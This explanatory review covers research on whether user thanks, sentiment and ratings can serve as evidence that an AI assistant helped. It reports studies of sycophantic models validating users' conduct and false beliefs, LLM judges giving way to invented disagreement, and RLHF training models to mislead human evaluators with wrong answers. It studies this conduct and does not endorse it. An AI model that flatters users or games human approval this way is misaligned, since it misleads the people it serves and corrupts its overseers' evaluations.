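A grader can also measure how positive or negative the user's message is, instead of how satisfied the user is. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tried this with 372 software developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the sentiment of each message that followed a reply from the assistant, on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive.

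At first, the model often misclassified pasted error messages as anger. Nam and colleagues therefore added a step for messages judged negative, in which a model extracted the words the developer had written and rated only those. Of about 36,000 user messages, roughly 7% were negative and 1% positive. The rest were either neutral or the first message in a conversation, with no earlier reply to react to. Developers had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of messages.

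Two of the researchers checked 150 messages by hand, 50 from each category. Their kappa was 0.72, far above the 0.20 in the ChatGPT study. They could see the assistant's replies and the surrounding messages, which probably helped. But they had also helped design the study, and they were labelling sentiment, which is easier to read directly from the words than satisfaction is. Their sample also had a larger share of positive and negative messages than an ordinary one, where most are neutral. Comparing the two kappas is therefore a poor way to judge how much the missing replies mattered.

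The model's label matched the researchers' in 75% of cases. Agreement was highest on negative messages, at 85%, and lowest on positive ones, at 69%. Only 32 messages had both a thumbs rating and a non-neutral sentiment, and among these, sentiment and ratings were significantly associated.

Nam and colleagues also found that developers whose messages were more positive in the first four weeks were slightly more likely to use the assistant again in the next four, with a correlation of 0.15. This is one of the few comparisons between words in a chat and something that happened later, but a developer can return to a tool without having benefited from it. The researchers warn that a user may be frustrated by a correct reply or satisfied with a subtly wrong one.

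*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, which counts gratitude as satisfaction, combined a score for the reply with the user's choice of words. The model DeepSeek-Reasoner scored replies from 1 to 5, and human reviewers checked a sample of its scores. The reviewers considered the quality of the reply and looked in the user's next message for gratitude and for words such as "no", "not" and "don't", which often indicated dissatisfaction. Matching words alone would count "no, that's all, thanks" as both satisfied and dissatisfied.

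*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* reports that the reviewers and the model agreed in over 87% of cases. Both read the same conversations, but neither could check their judgments against the user's own opinion. In a later test on 112 conversations, language models tended to give higher satisfaction scores than the human annotators. Those annotators were students estimating how users had felt, so they may have been wrong too.

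### Differences between users

The graders described so far apply the same standard to people who thank an assistant for everything and people who never do. Wang and colleagues compared graders with the scores that 90 users gave to replies, and tried adjusting the standard to each user. Their grader began with a summary of the user's earlier ratings, including what had separated a 3 from a 4, and a 4 from a 5, for that user.

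This helped most with finding replies that users disliked. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.37 (1 is perfect) for their grader on this task, compared with 0.17 to 0.30 for language models that had no information about the user, including a version of SPUR that scored 0.30. In a smaller test with 20 users, removing the summary reduced the same model's F1 from 0.35 to 0.05, before any adjustment to its scores.

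The grader did not see the user's next message, so the study can't show whether knowing a user's history makes thanks easier to interpret, though it probably does. If a user has thanked the assistant in each of their last 50 conversations, another "thank you" is almost uninformative, while the first one from a user who normally just leaves might be quite informative. But even a grader that knew each user's habits perfectly would be estimating whether the user approved of the response, rather than whether it helped them.

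### Whether a visible "thank you" sways a judge

All the graders above estimate how the user felt. Other graders, often called judges, assess the answer itself, for example whether it is accurate or safe. A judge that reads the whole transcript also reads the user's thanks, which might make it grade the answer more leniently.

People who rate conversations seem to use the user's reaction. In *Beyond Turing* (2019), human raters assessed a system's reply twice, first seeing only the conversation up to that point and then also seeing the user's next message. Across four sets of conversations, the raters agreed much more when they could see the next message. The researchers concluded that the next message made the quality of the reply clearer.

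Higher agreement among raters doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. If every rater adopts the user's opinion, they will all agree even when the user is wrong. Three dermatologists might disagree about whether a photograph shows a melanoma, while three laypeople who read "thank you, such a relief" would probably all say the conversation went well.

Whether raters should see the user's reaction depends on what they are rating. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), a study of paid online raters, those judging a reply's usefulness could see the user's next message, but those judging its relevance could not. This division is sensible because a user is a good source on whether a restaurant suggestion was useful to them, but may also be pleased by a false statement.

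Most of the available evidence on language models is about a different kind of influence. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models as judges of material such as possibly toxic or unsafe text. After a judge gave its verdict, the researchers challenged it in a way such as expressing mild doubt, offering a counterargument, or claiming that an expert disagreed or that three independent reviewers all disagreed.

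Asking again without adding any relevant information changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. A single mild doubt, counterargument or appeal to an expert changed about 20% on average. The invented reviewers changed about 27%, the largest effect of any first challenge. When another language model argued with the judge for ten rounds and adapted its case, most verdicts changed. Where the researchers had correct labels, verdicts moved away from those labels far more often than towards them.

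GPT-5 changed its verdict after about 32% of first challenges, compared with 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary material.

The test with invented reviewers is the closest of these to a user's thanks, because both tell the judge what someone else thinks. Psychologists call adopting an opinion because others hold it the bandwagon effect. But the reviewers directly challenged a verdict the judge had already given, while a "thank you" comes before the verdict and is addressed to the assistant. Thanks could have a smaller effect, because nobody is pressing the judge to change its mind, or a larger one, because the judge has not yet committed to a verdict. *Jagged Judges* shows that many models give way to other people's opinions, but its percentages can't be applied to thanks in a transcript.

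Hiding every reaction would remove useful information, because users sometimes have evidence that a judge lacks, such as from running the program or eating at the restaurant. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that a judge without the user's correction often failed to prefer the reply that had fixed the problem. When a judge changes its score after reading a reaction, the change may therefore reflect new information or only deference to the user.

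### Scoring the same transcript with and without the reaction

None of the experiments above gave a model judge the same answer with and without a user's thanks. The test is simple to describe. It needs a set of conversations in which someone has established independently whether the answer was right, such as mathematical problems or skin lesions with a laboratory diagnosis. The same judge then scores the answer in several versions of each transcript:

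| Version | What the user writes after the answer |
|---|---|
| Masked | Nothing, because the transcript stops at the answer |
| Neutral | "I have another question" |
| Thanks | "Thank you, such a relief" |
| Reversed | "That doesn't sound right to me" |

The instructions should tell the judge to assess only the answer. The neutral version is needed because any extra message might affect the score, whatever its content. The researchers would also have to cut the rest of the conversation, since a reply such as "You're welcome, I'm so glad I could help" would reveal that the user had thanked the assistant, even in versions where the thanks had been removed. They would need to score each version several times, because *Jagged Judges* found that some verdicts change even when nothing relevant has changed.

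Adding the same thanks to every answer, right or wrong, makes the thanks useless as evidence of correctness, so any effect on the score is a bias. Suppose a judge grades 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. With the reactions masked, it approves 80 of the correct answers and 40 of the incorrect ones. With thanks added, it approves 90 and 60. Its approval rate rises from 60% to 75%, but the likelihood ratio of its approval falls from 2 to 1.5, so approval is now weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

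A second comparison would show the judge the users' real reactions. If its verdicts are more accurate than when the reactions are masked, the reactions carry information that the judge can use. The result could easily differ between kinds of reaction. A user who writes "Thanks, that fixed the build error" is reporting a result that the judge may have no other way to learn, while a user who writes "thanks, that makes sense" is reporting only that they accepted the explanation. If the results do differ, a developer might show the judge the first kind and mask the second.

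Developers can run a rough version of this check on their own conversations without knowing which answers were right. They score each transcript twice, once in full and once with everything after the answer removed, and look for the largest differences. These show which conversations scored high because of the user's reaction. They don't show which score is correct, but someone with the relevant expertise can then read those conversations to judge.

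## How validation and flattery raise approval

People tend to rate a reply more highly when it tells them they were right, even if most other people would say they were wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Validation means telling users that their view, feeling or conduct is right. It is not always sycophancy, because it can be accurate. The experiments measured approval ratings and intentions, so they don't show whether validated users also say thanks more often in the chat.

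### Experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues took much of their material from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts in which readers had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-5, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Anthropic writes that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next but has not disappeared.

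In one experiment, 804 participants each read about one of four such conflicts, imagined being the author, and then read one of two kinds of AI reply, assigned at random. The validating replies were messages in which GPT-4o had sided with the author. For the other kind, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite those messages in the same style but with the Reddit readers' verdict and arguments.

In another, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. After the reply or the chat, participants answered questions about the conflict and the model. The table shows how much higher or lower the validated participants scored.

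| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to use the model again | +13% | +13% |

In the remaining experiment, 801 people imagined the same conflicts, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply. Validation raised the quality ratings by about 15% this time. Participants preferred replies they thought a person had written, but validation changed their view of the conflict about as much regardless of who they thought had written the reply.

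Cheng and colleagues also looked at what participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving reply, 75% of these messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a validating one. This is the closest the experiments came to observing behaviour, although participants did not send the messages about imagined conflicts.

The effect on ratings is modest. In the live chat, the 9% increase is about half a point on a seven-point scale, which implies averages of roughly 5.6 for validated participants and 5.1 even for those told for eight rounds that they were in the wrong. The published confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If one participant were drawn at random from each group, the validated one would therefore have given the higher rating only about 59% of the time, counting ties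 as half.

A single high rating is therefore very weak evidence of whether the assistant sided with the user, but an average over hundreds of ratings is much stronger evidence. With 400 people in each group, the difference was unmistakable. A developer who compares two models by their average rating will tend to choose the one that takes users' side, unless the other is better in some way that also raises its ratings.

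### Validation compared with disapproval

All of these comparisons were between a model that approved of the user's conduct and one that condemned it. The extra 9% could come from users liking validation, disliking criticism, or both. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because they found that people often interpreted neutral replies as implicit approval. If users generally do this, an assistant can validate them by answering the question without challenging their account of events.

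*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) separates the two effects better. It compares an AI that affirms users' views with one that presents several perspectives without taking sides, and two of its studies add a third AI that questions users and argues against them. But the effect in its title concerns users' interactions with other people, so it isn't evidence about how users rate the AI.

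The live chat results are also hard to interpret because participants discussed ambiguous disputes that nobody else had judged, and the disapproving model was told to find fault with every participant. Some had presumably done nothing wrong, and they were right to give a low rating to a model that kept insisting they had. Being less willing to apologise also does not harm someone who owes no apology.

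This objection applies less to the imagined conflicts, because Reddit readers had already judged the posters to be at fault. Reddit readers can be wrong too, but Cheng and colleagues found similar results on the models' behaviour when paid online workers were the judges. Ratings also rose by 9% in the imagined conflicts, so unjustified criticism is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Participants in that experiment were judging a reply to someone else's problem, though, so each design partly makes up for the other's weakness.

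### Flattery that users notice

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chat mostly did not notice that the validating model was biased toward agreeing with them. If they had, they might have rated it lower. The researchers report that participants called this model "objective", "fair" and the like about as often as other participants said this of the disapproving model.

The wording of the replies may explain this. According to Stanford (2026), where most of the researchers work, the models rarely told users they were "right" and tended to use neutral, academic language instead. One user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

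In the first experiment with imagined conflicts, half the replies had the casual, intimate tone of a close friend and half were more machine-like. Cheng and colleagues found that tone had no significant effect on the quality ratings or on participants' belief that they were in the right. The verdict on the conflict raised approval, so a developer who removed the compliments and exclamation marks from an assistant's replies would do little to reduce this kind of validation.

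An assistant can also validate a belief without expressing any opinion of it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) asked people to work out the rule behind a series of numbers with a chatbot's help. The rule was that the numbers were even, but people tended to start with a narrower guess. An unmodified GPT chatbot offered examples that fitted the user's guess, much like a chatbot instructed to confirm it. Only 5.9% of people using the unmodified chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. Every example could be correct, and each would have given users another reason to think the chatbot was helping.

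The effects on belief extend beyond quarrels and puzzles. The main finding of a 2025 preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues is its title, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Overconfident users make transcripts especially hard to interpret, because they will express agreement more firmly when they have less reason to agree.

Some users notice flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what ChatGPT users wrote about the problem. Some said that once they realised ChatGPT would validate any position, its feedback became meaningless and they no longer knew which replies to believe. Others gained confidence from its praise, then lost motivation and doubted their work when they realised it was flattery. In 2025, users publicly objected to an update that made GPT-4o conspicuously flattering,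 and OpenAI withdrew it.

The first complaint also involves a likelihood ratio, this time for the praise a user receives. If ChatGPT praises good and bad poems equally, its praise has a ratio of 1, and the poet learns nothing from it about the poem's quality. But users who notice this usually do so after many conversations, and their earlier transcripts may still contain thanks. These accounts also come from people who chose to write about the subject, so they can't show how many users notice flattery or how much those users lower their ratings in response.

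Quiet validation may raise approval while obvious flattery lowers it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that users' preferences might shift once someone points out the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. An experiment could test this by telling half the participants beforehand that the model agrees with everyone. If they gave lower ratings than the other half, the higher ratings would have depended on users misunderstanding what the model's agreement meant.

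### Thumbs ratings of conversations with Claude

Users of a real product also seem to approve of validation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Anthropic's assistant, Claude, might weaken a user's own judgement. They distinguished three risks:

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| The user comes to believe something false | Claude confirms that the user's colleagues are spying on them |
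| The user adopts Claude's moral judgements in place of their own | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and the user accepts it |
| The user hands over a personal decision | Claude writes a break-up message and the user sends it |

They call these risks disempowerment potential, because a transcript seldom shows whether the harm took place. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, validating a questionable belief counts as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe.

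Sharma and colleagues applied this to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic reports severe potential in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for personal decisions. Moderate cases were several times as common, at about 1 in 245 for false beliefs. Where Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, it mostly did so by agreeing with something the user already thought, and seldom made up the false claim itself.

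The ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three risks, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations in general.

Sharma and colleagues could not compare these ratings with what the same users would have given a different answer, so the difference might come from the users or their topics. They found the same pattern in every topic, however, so it isn't simply that programmers press thumbs-down when code fails. Conversation length could still matter, because many of the worrying conversations went on for dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and someone who talks to an assistant for that long probably likes it already. The thumbs data also cover only people who chose to rate, and Anthropic expects them to over-represent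 both very good and very bad conversations.

The labels are another source of doubt. Opus 4.5 came within one level of a human's rating in more than 95% of cases, but this is a lenient test with only four levels. A model that rated every case "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Cheng and colleagues found higher approval when they assigned validation at random in a few staged situations. Sharma and colleagues also found higher approval in ordinary use, where they could not assign validation. Because both studies found this, the result is less likely to be only a product of either method.

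### Users who believed and users who regretted

Sharma and colleagues found user messages suggesting that the harm had already happened in a small share of the December conversations, 0.048% for false beliefs and 0.018% for regretted or inauthentic actions. They think both figures are probably too low, since many users would never come back to report the harm.

In one group of about 50 conversations, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and other false accounts of their lives. The researchers used a tool that protects privacy by summarising groups of conversations. Its summaries include illustrative phrases, not exact quotations, such as "you've opened my eyes", "this makes so much sense" and "thank you for saving the day Claude". Users in this group appeared to have ended relationships and sent confrontational messages because of their beliefs, which most still held, and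 some had lost money.

Another group, also of about 50, had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, often to partners, former partners or relatives. They used phrases such as "I regretted it instantly", "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things".

Users who had adopted false beliefs gave a thumbs-up more often than average. The share of thumbs-up was well below average in conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs.

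This is probably evidence that users withdraw their approval when they discover the harm, but the method exaggerates the contrast because the classifier in effect sorted conversations partly by how satisfied the user sounded. It used signs such as regret to identify cases where a harmful action had taken place, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. To identify users who had adopted a false belief, it used signs such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that are likely to press thumbs-up.

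Regret depends on feedback from the world. A person who messages an ex-partner may get an angry reply within minutes, while the chat is still open. A person who now believes that the neighbours are part of a plot may never see anything they accept as proof that they are wrong. The woman with the mole would find out eventually, but too late to change her thanks or her rating.

A grader that counted expressed satisfaction would give the conspiracy conversations high scores, because "Thank you for saving the day" would count as gratitude and "this makes so much sense" as agreement. A grader that also read the rest of the conversation might notice that the belief was implausible, but to give a low score it would have to put more weight on its own judgment of the facts than on the user's evident satisfaction.

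### Whether a preference model shares this taste

Many developers train a preference model to predict which replies people would prefer, then use its scores as the reward instead of training directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one such preference model gives higher scores to replies that carry the risks above.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with the user inviting a disempowering reply, for example by asking Claude to confirm a claim or tell them what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to draw one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 labelled every reply as disempowering or not. A reply that decided a moral question for the user would count as disempowering, while one that asked about the user's values would not.

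The test itself used best-of-N sampling, in which one takes N replies to the same message and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. The larger N is, the more the result depends on what the preference model likes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of replies are disempowering and N is 4:

| Preference model | Share of kept replies that are disempowering |
|---|---|
| Has no preference either way | 40% |
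| Always picks a disempowering reply if there is one | 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87% |
| Always avoids a disempowering reply if it can | 0.4⁴ ≈ 3% |

Sharma and colleagues compared a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, with two artificial ones that behaved like the last two rows. As N increased, the standard model did not change the share of disempowering replies much, so it behaved most like the first row.

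This is more reassuring than the thumbs results, because a preference model that had simply learned users' taste for such replies would have raised their share. But the model did little to protect users, and sometimes scored a disempowering reply above a better one. The conversations were artificial, and the researchers' grader sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, so a small preference in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

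### From ratings to words in the chat

Most of this evidence isn't about what users write to an assistant:

| Study | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Ratings of the model, intentions, and a message to the other person |
| Sharma and colleagues | Thumbs ratings, and signs of belief or regret in the chat |
| *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* | Whether people found the correct rule |
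| *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* | Users' accounts of how flattery affected them |

The results on ratings apply to thanks only if users who approve of a reply are more likely to say so in the chat. This has reasonable support. Lin and colleagues found that gratitude in Copilot conversations was associated with thumbs-up ratings, and the ChatGPT classifier labeled more messages as satisfied after a thumbs-up than after a thumbs-down.

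The connection must also hold when the approval comes from validation, which is less certain. A user whose program finally runs has a natural moment to say thanks, but one whom the assistant has supported in a quarrel with her sister may just carry on talking about her sister. The summaries by Sharma and colleagues contain expressions of satisfaction from users in this position, such as "you're right" after a moral verdict and "perfect" after a ready-made message, but they don't show that these were more common than in other conversations.

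Criticism could affect users' messages more than their ratings. A user who is told he was in the wrong might reply "but she started it", which would probably count as dissatisfaction, and still give the model 5 out of 7 once he has calmed down. In that case, the difference in satisfied messages between a validating assistant and an honest one would be larger than the 9% difference in ratings.

Politeness, by contrast, weakens the effect of validation on thanks, because some people give thanks whatever they think. In the earlier invented example, 35% of users who feel helped say thanks, and so do 10% of those who don't feel helped. If validation raised the share who feel helped from 60% to 70%, the rate of thanks would rise only from 25% to 27.5%. A researcher would need about 5,000 conversations with each of two assistants to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical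 standard. A company with millions of users could collect that many in a day.

The live-chat design would be a good way to settle the question. It already assigns validation at random, produces a transcript and collects a rating afterwards, so someone could count the thanks and agreement in each group and compare the difference with the difference in ratings. The one change needed would be to let participants stop whenever they like instead of after a fixed eight rounds, because they might then end the chat differently, either with a thank-you or by closing the window in annoyance.

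Until someone runs that test, the idea that validation increases thanks is only a plausible inference. It is consistent with the data on topics. Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential most often in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and relationships belong to the group of topics with the highest ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied messages in ChatGPT.

### When validation is the help

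Validation is sometimes accurate. On the general advice questions that Cheng and colleagues collected, which weren't limited to people whom others had found at fault, human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of the answers that took a side. An assistant that never told anyone they were right would also be inaccurate, and it would fail people who doubt themselves for no good reason. If a woman asks whether it was selfish to leave a violent partner, the correct answer is "no, it wasn't", and her relief would be a response to something true.

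Sycophancy can also comfort people. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), which is mostly about the risks of sycophancy, says it can provide emotional support in the short term but warns that users may become dependent on it. Some of the ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* said that validation had helped their mental health, and a few compared it to established methods of psychotherapy. These are users' own reports, with no comparison to how a less agreeable assistant would have affected them.

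An assistant can validate a user's feelings ("Anyone would be hurt by that") or their conduct ("You were right to shout at her"). A therapist can validate the feelings of a client who behaved badly without misleading them. Cheng and colleagues tested only validation of conduct, so their results don't count against acknowledging how someone feels. An assistant could do that and still disagree about the shouting, though it might get lower ratings for disagreeing.

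Users may also want someone on their side. In July 2026 the journal *Science* published a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, in which a biologist, Shaoshuai Meng, accepted the experiments' causal finding but raised questions about method and interpretation. Cheng and colleagues replied that the right human comparison depends on the role an assistant is playing. They had compared the models with people who had no stake in the conflict, which suits someone who wants an outside opinion. A close friend might agree more readily, but also has a reputation to protect and has to live with the consequences. They left open whether friends would behave more like the models.

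If users knowingly ask for sympathy, it is hard to say that giving it to them was unhelpful. Sharma and colleagues likewise allow that high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. But the users who called the validating model "objective" seem to have thought they were getting an outside opinion, so they were approving of a service they hadn't received.

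Validation can earn thanks whether or not it is accurate, so counting thanks can rank a flattering assistant above an honest one that helps more people. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask an assistant about a conflict, and half of them were in the wrong. 40% of people say thanks when told they were right, and 20% when told they were wrong. An honest assistant helps all 1,000 by answering accurately and receives 300 thank-yous. An assistant that tells everyone they were right helps only the 500 for whom this is true, but receives 400.

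The thanks the honest assistant receives mostly indicate who got good news. Two-thirds come from people who were in the right, although it helped the others just as much, and perhaps more, since they had something to learn.

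## Approval of answers that are wrong

People often ask an assistant a question because they don't know the answer, so it's hard for them to tell whether the reply is right. They can judge how clear and confident it sounds, but a wrong answer can be both, so it can win nearly as much approval as a correct one, even without flattery.

### Laypeople's ratings of medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) compared laypeople's ratings of medical answers with physicians' judgments. They took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them as well. Four physicians then judged the accuracy of each GPT-3 answer. The researchers classed 56% of the answers as accurate and the rest as inaccurate, including many that the physicians were only unsure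 about.

In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions and one answer to each, without knowing who had written the answers. They imagined being the patient and rated each answer, mostly on scales from 1 to 5.

| | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
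| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Easy to understand | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Laypeople judged 95% of accurate AI answers "valid", but also 87% of inaccurate ones. A verdict of "valid" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.09 and raises the probability that an answer was accurate from 56% to only 58%. "Not valid" is more informative. Laypeople gave that verdict to 5% of accurate answers and 13% of inaccurate ones, so it lowers the probability to 33%. The same figures would arise if about 8% of participants could recognise an inaccurate answer and the others judged it as they would an accurate one.

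In one of the questions, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The HealthTap doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Someone who doesn't know where the air comes from has little reason to prefer the doctor's answer, and GPT-3's may even sound more careful.

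Clear writing may explain part of the approval. Participants found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' answers, some of which contained typing errors, and tended to rate the AI answers higher. But Shekar and colleagues did not vary clarity while keeping content the same, so the experiment can't show that clarity caused the higher ratings.

Participants may also have been more discerning than the ratio of 1.09 suggests. The physicians who sorted the answers knew that an AI had written them. In another test, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers lower than doctors' answers, while physicians who didn't know rated the two about equally. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may therefore have been acceptable, in which case participants were right to approve of them.

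### Accepting a model's suggestions

Shekar and colleagues' participants read single answers to other people's questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which some participants had their own conversations with a model before making a decision. In everyday medical scenarios, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom decided what care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a health website.

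The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than the group without the models. Those using the models chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the other group.

Bean and colleagues asked participants afterwards how much they trusted language models and whether they would recommend them. Those ratings are about the models in general, so they can't show whether people approved of wrong answers. The medical conditions participants listed are more useful, because listing a condition the model suggested is a form of agreement.

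On average the models suggested 2.21 conditions in a conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants went on to list, 38.7% were correct, so people were only slightly better at choosing than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Suppose that everything on their lists came from the model. The likelihood ratio of accepting a suggestion is then the odds that a listed condition was correct, divided by the odds for all the suggestions:

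LR = (0.387 / 0.613) / (0.340 / 0.660) ≈ 1.2

This is a rough estimate, because some participants will have added conditions of their own. But it is close to the 1.09 from the study of single answers.

The AI's apparent confidence affected some of these decisions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In another case, two people sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The second user could not tell from the reply alone that it was wrong.

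Ignoring the user's reaction would only partly solve the grader's problem. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out information the model needed. Only 7 of those 16 users supplied more of it later. Like the model, a grader reading such a transcript doesn't know about the symptoms the user left out, so advice that is wrong for the patient may look sensible.

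### Novices with an agreeable assistant

People can also give an assistant good ratings while their work fails. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to each repair two faulty models, one with an agreeable chatbot and the other with a corrective one. The students had 10 to 15 minutes for each model.

Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received a note on what the student seemed to have misunderstood. The researchers told the agreeable chatbot to support the student's ideas anyway. The corrective chatbot had no such instruction and usually corrected the student. It was probably more accurate than an ordinary assistant, because the model that wrote the notes had seen the solutions.

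Bo and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the faulty model and a fully repaired one each student closed. Students closed 49.3% of it on average with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one, which was not significantly different from no improvement. Yet they did not rate the two chatbots significantly differently on how helpful, reliable or enjoyable they were. When asked what differences they had noticed, 17 of the 24 students (71%) mentioned nothing related to agreement.

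With only 24 students, the study could easily have missed a small difference in ratings. But when students rated the result, they agreed more strongly that their model had improved after using the corrective chatbot, probably because they could see the model's scores on the screen. A developer might therefore learn more by asking "Did it work?" than "Was the assistant helpful?"

Users don't necessarily blame the assistant when they see that the work has gone badly. One student thought their own uninformed questions had made them do worse with the agreeable chatbot. Users can also disapprove of an assistant that gives correct advice. Another student wrongly believed that the model was not overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere). When the corrective chatbot said that it was, the student ignored the advice and gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability.

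### Feeling of learning and measured learning

Students have made a similar mistake about human teachers. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses either to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or to active classes that included group work and feedback from the instructor. Both groups received the same content and handouts, and the instructor did not try to persuade them that either method was better.

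Students in the active classes learned more than students in the lectures but felt they had learned less. Deslauriers told The Hechinger Report (*College students often don’t know when they’re learning*) that students who hear a brilliant lecturer feel they are learning but won't remember the material an hour later. In interviews, some students complained that the active classes were disjointed and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes.

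Measurements from the physics courses show that feeling helped can differ from being helped, since students felt they learned more from the less effective method. An AI tutor can also teach either by explaining a solution smoothly or by having the student attempt it first. If its users react as the physics students did, a developer who compares two tutors by how much students say they learned could choose the worse one.

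The result compares two teaching methods. It doesn't show that, within one class, the students who felt they had learned the most had learned the least. The gap may also shrink with experience, though over a much longer period than a single chat. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method*, students can discover the value of active classes over a semester, although their learning may suffer at the start.

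### Training on human approval

Training can make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people would rate highly. The researchers used it on two small models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers knew which answers were correct, so they could compare approval with correctness before and after training.

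People then judged whether the answers were right, and earned more for correct judgments. Those judging answers to the questions had three minutes for each. The programming students had ten minutes per program and could run it and write tests for it. The last two columns of the table cover only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| What the training rewarded | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
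|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that general chatbot users would prefer | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Answers that people judging this task would approve | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs that passed two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. If these approval rates are typical of wrong answers, they limit how informative approval could be. Even if the students had approved every correct program, the likelihood ratio of their approval would have been 3.4 before training (100% divided by 29.6%) and 2.1 afterwards.

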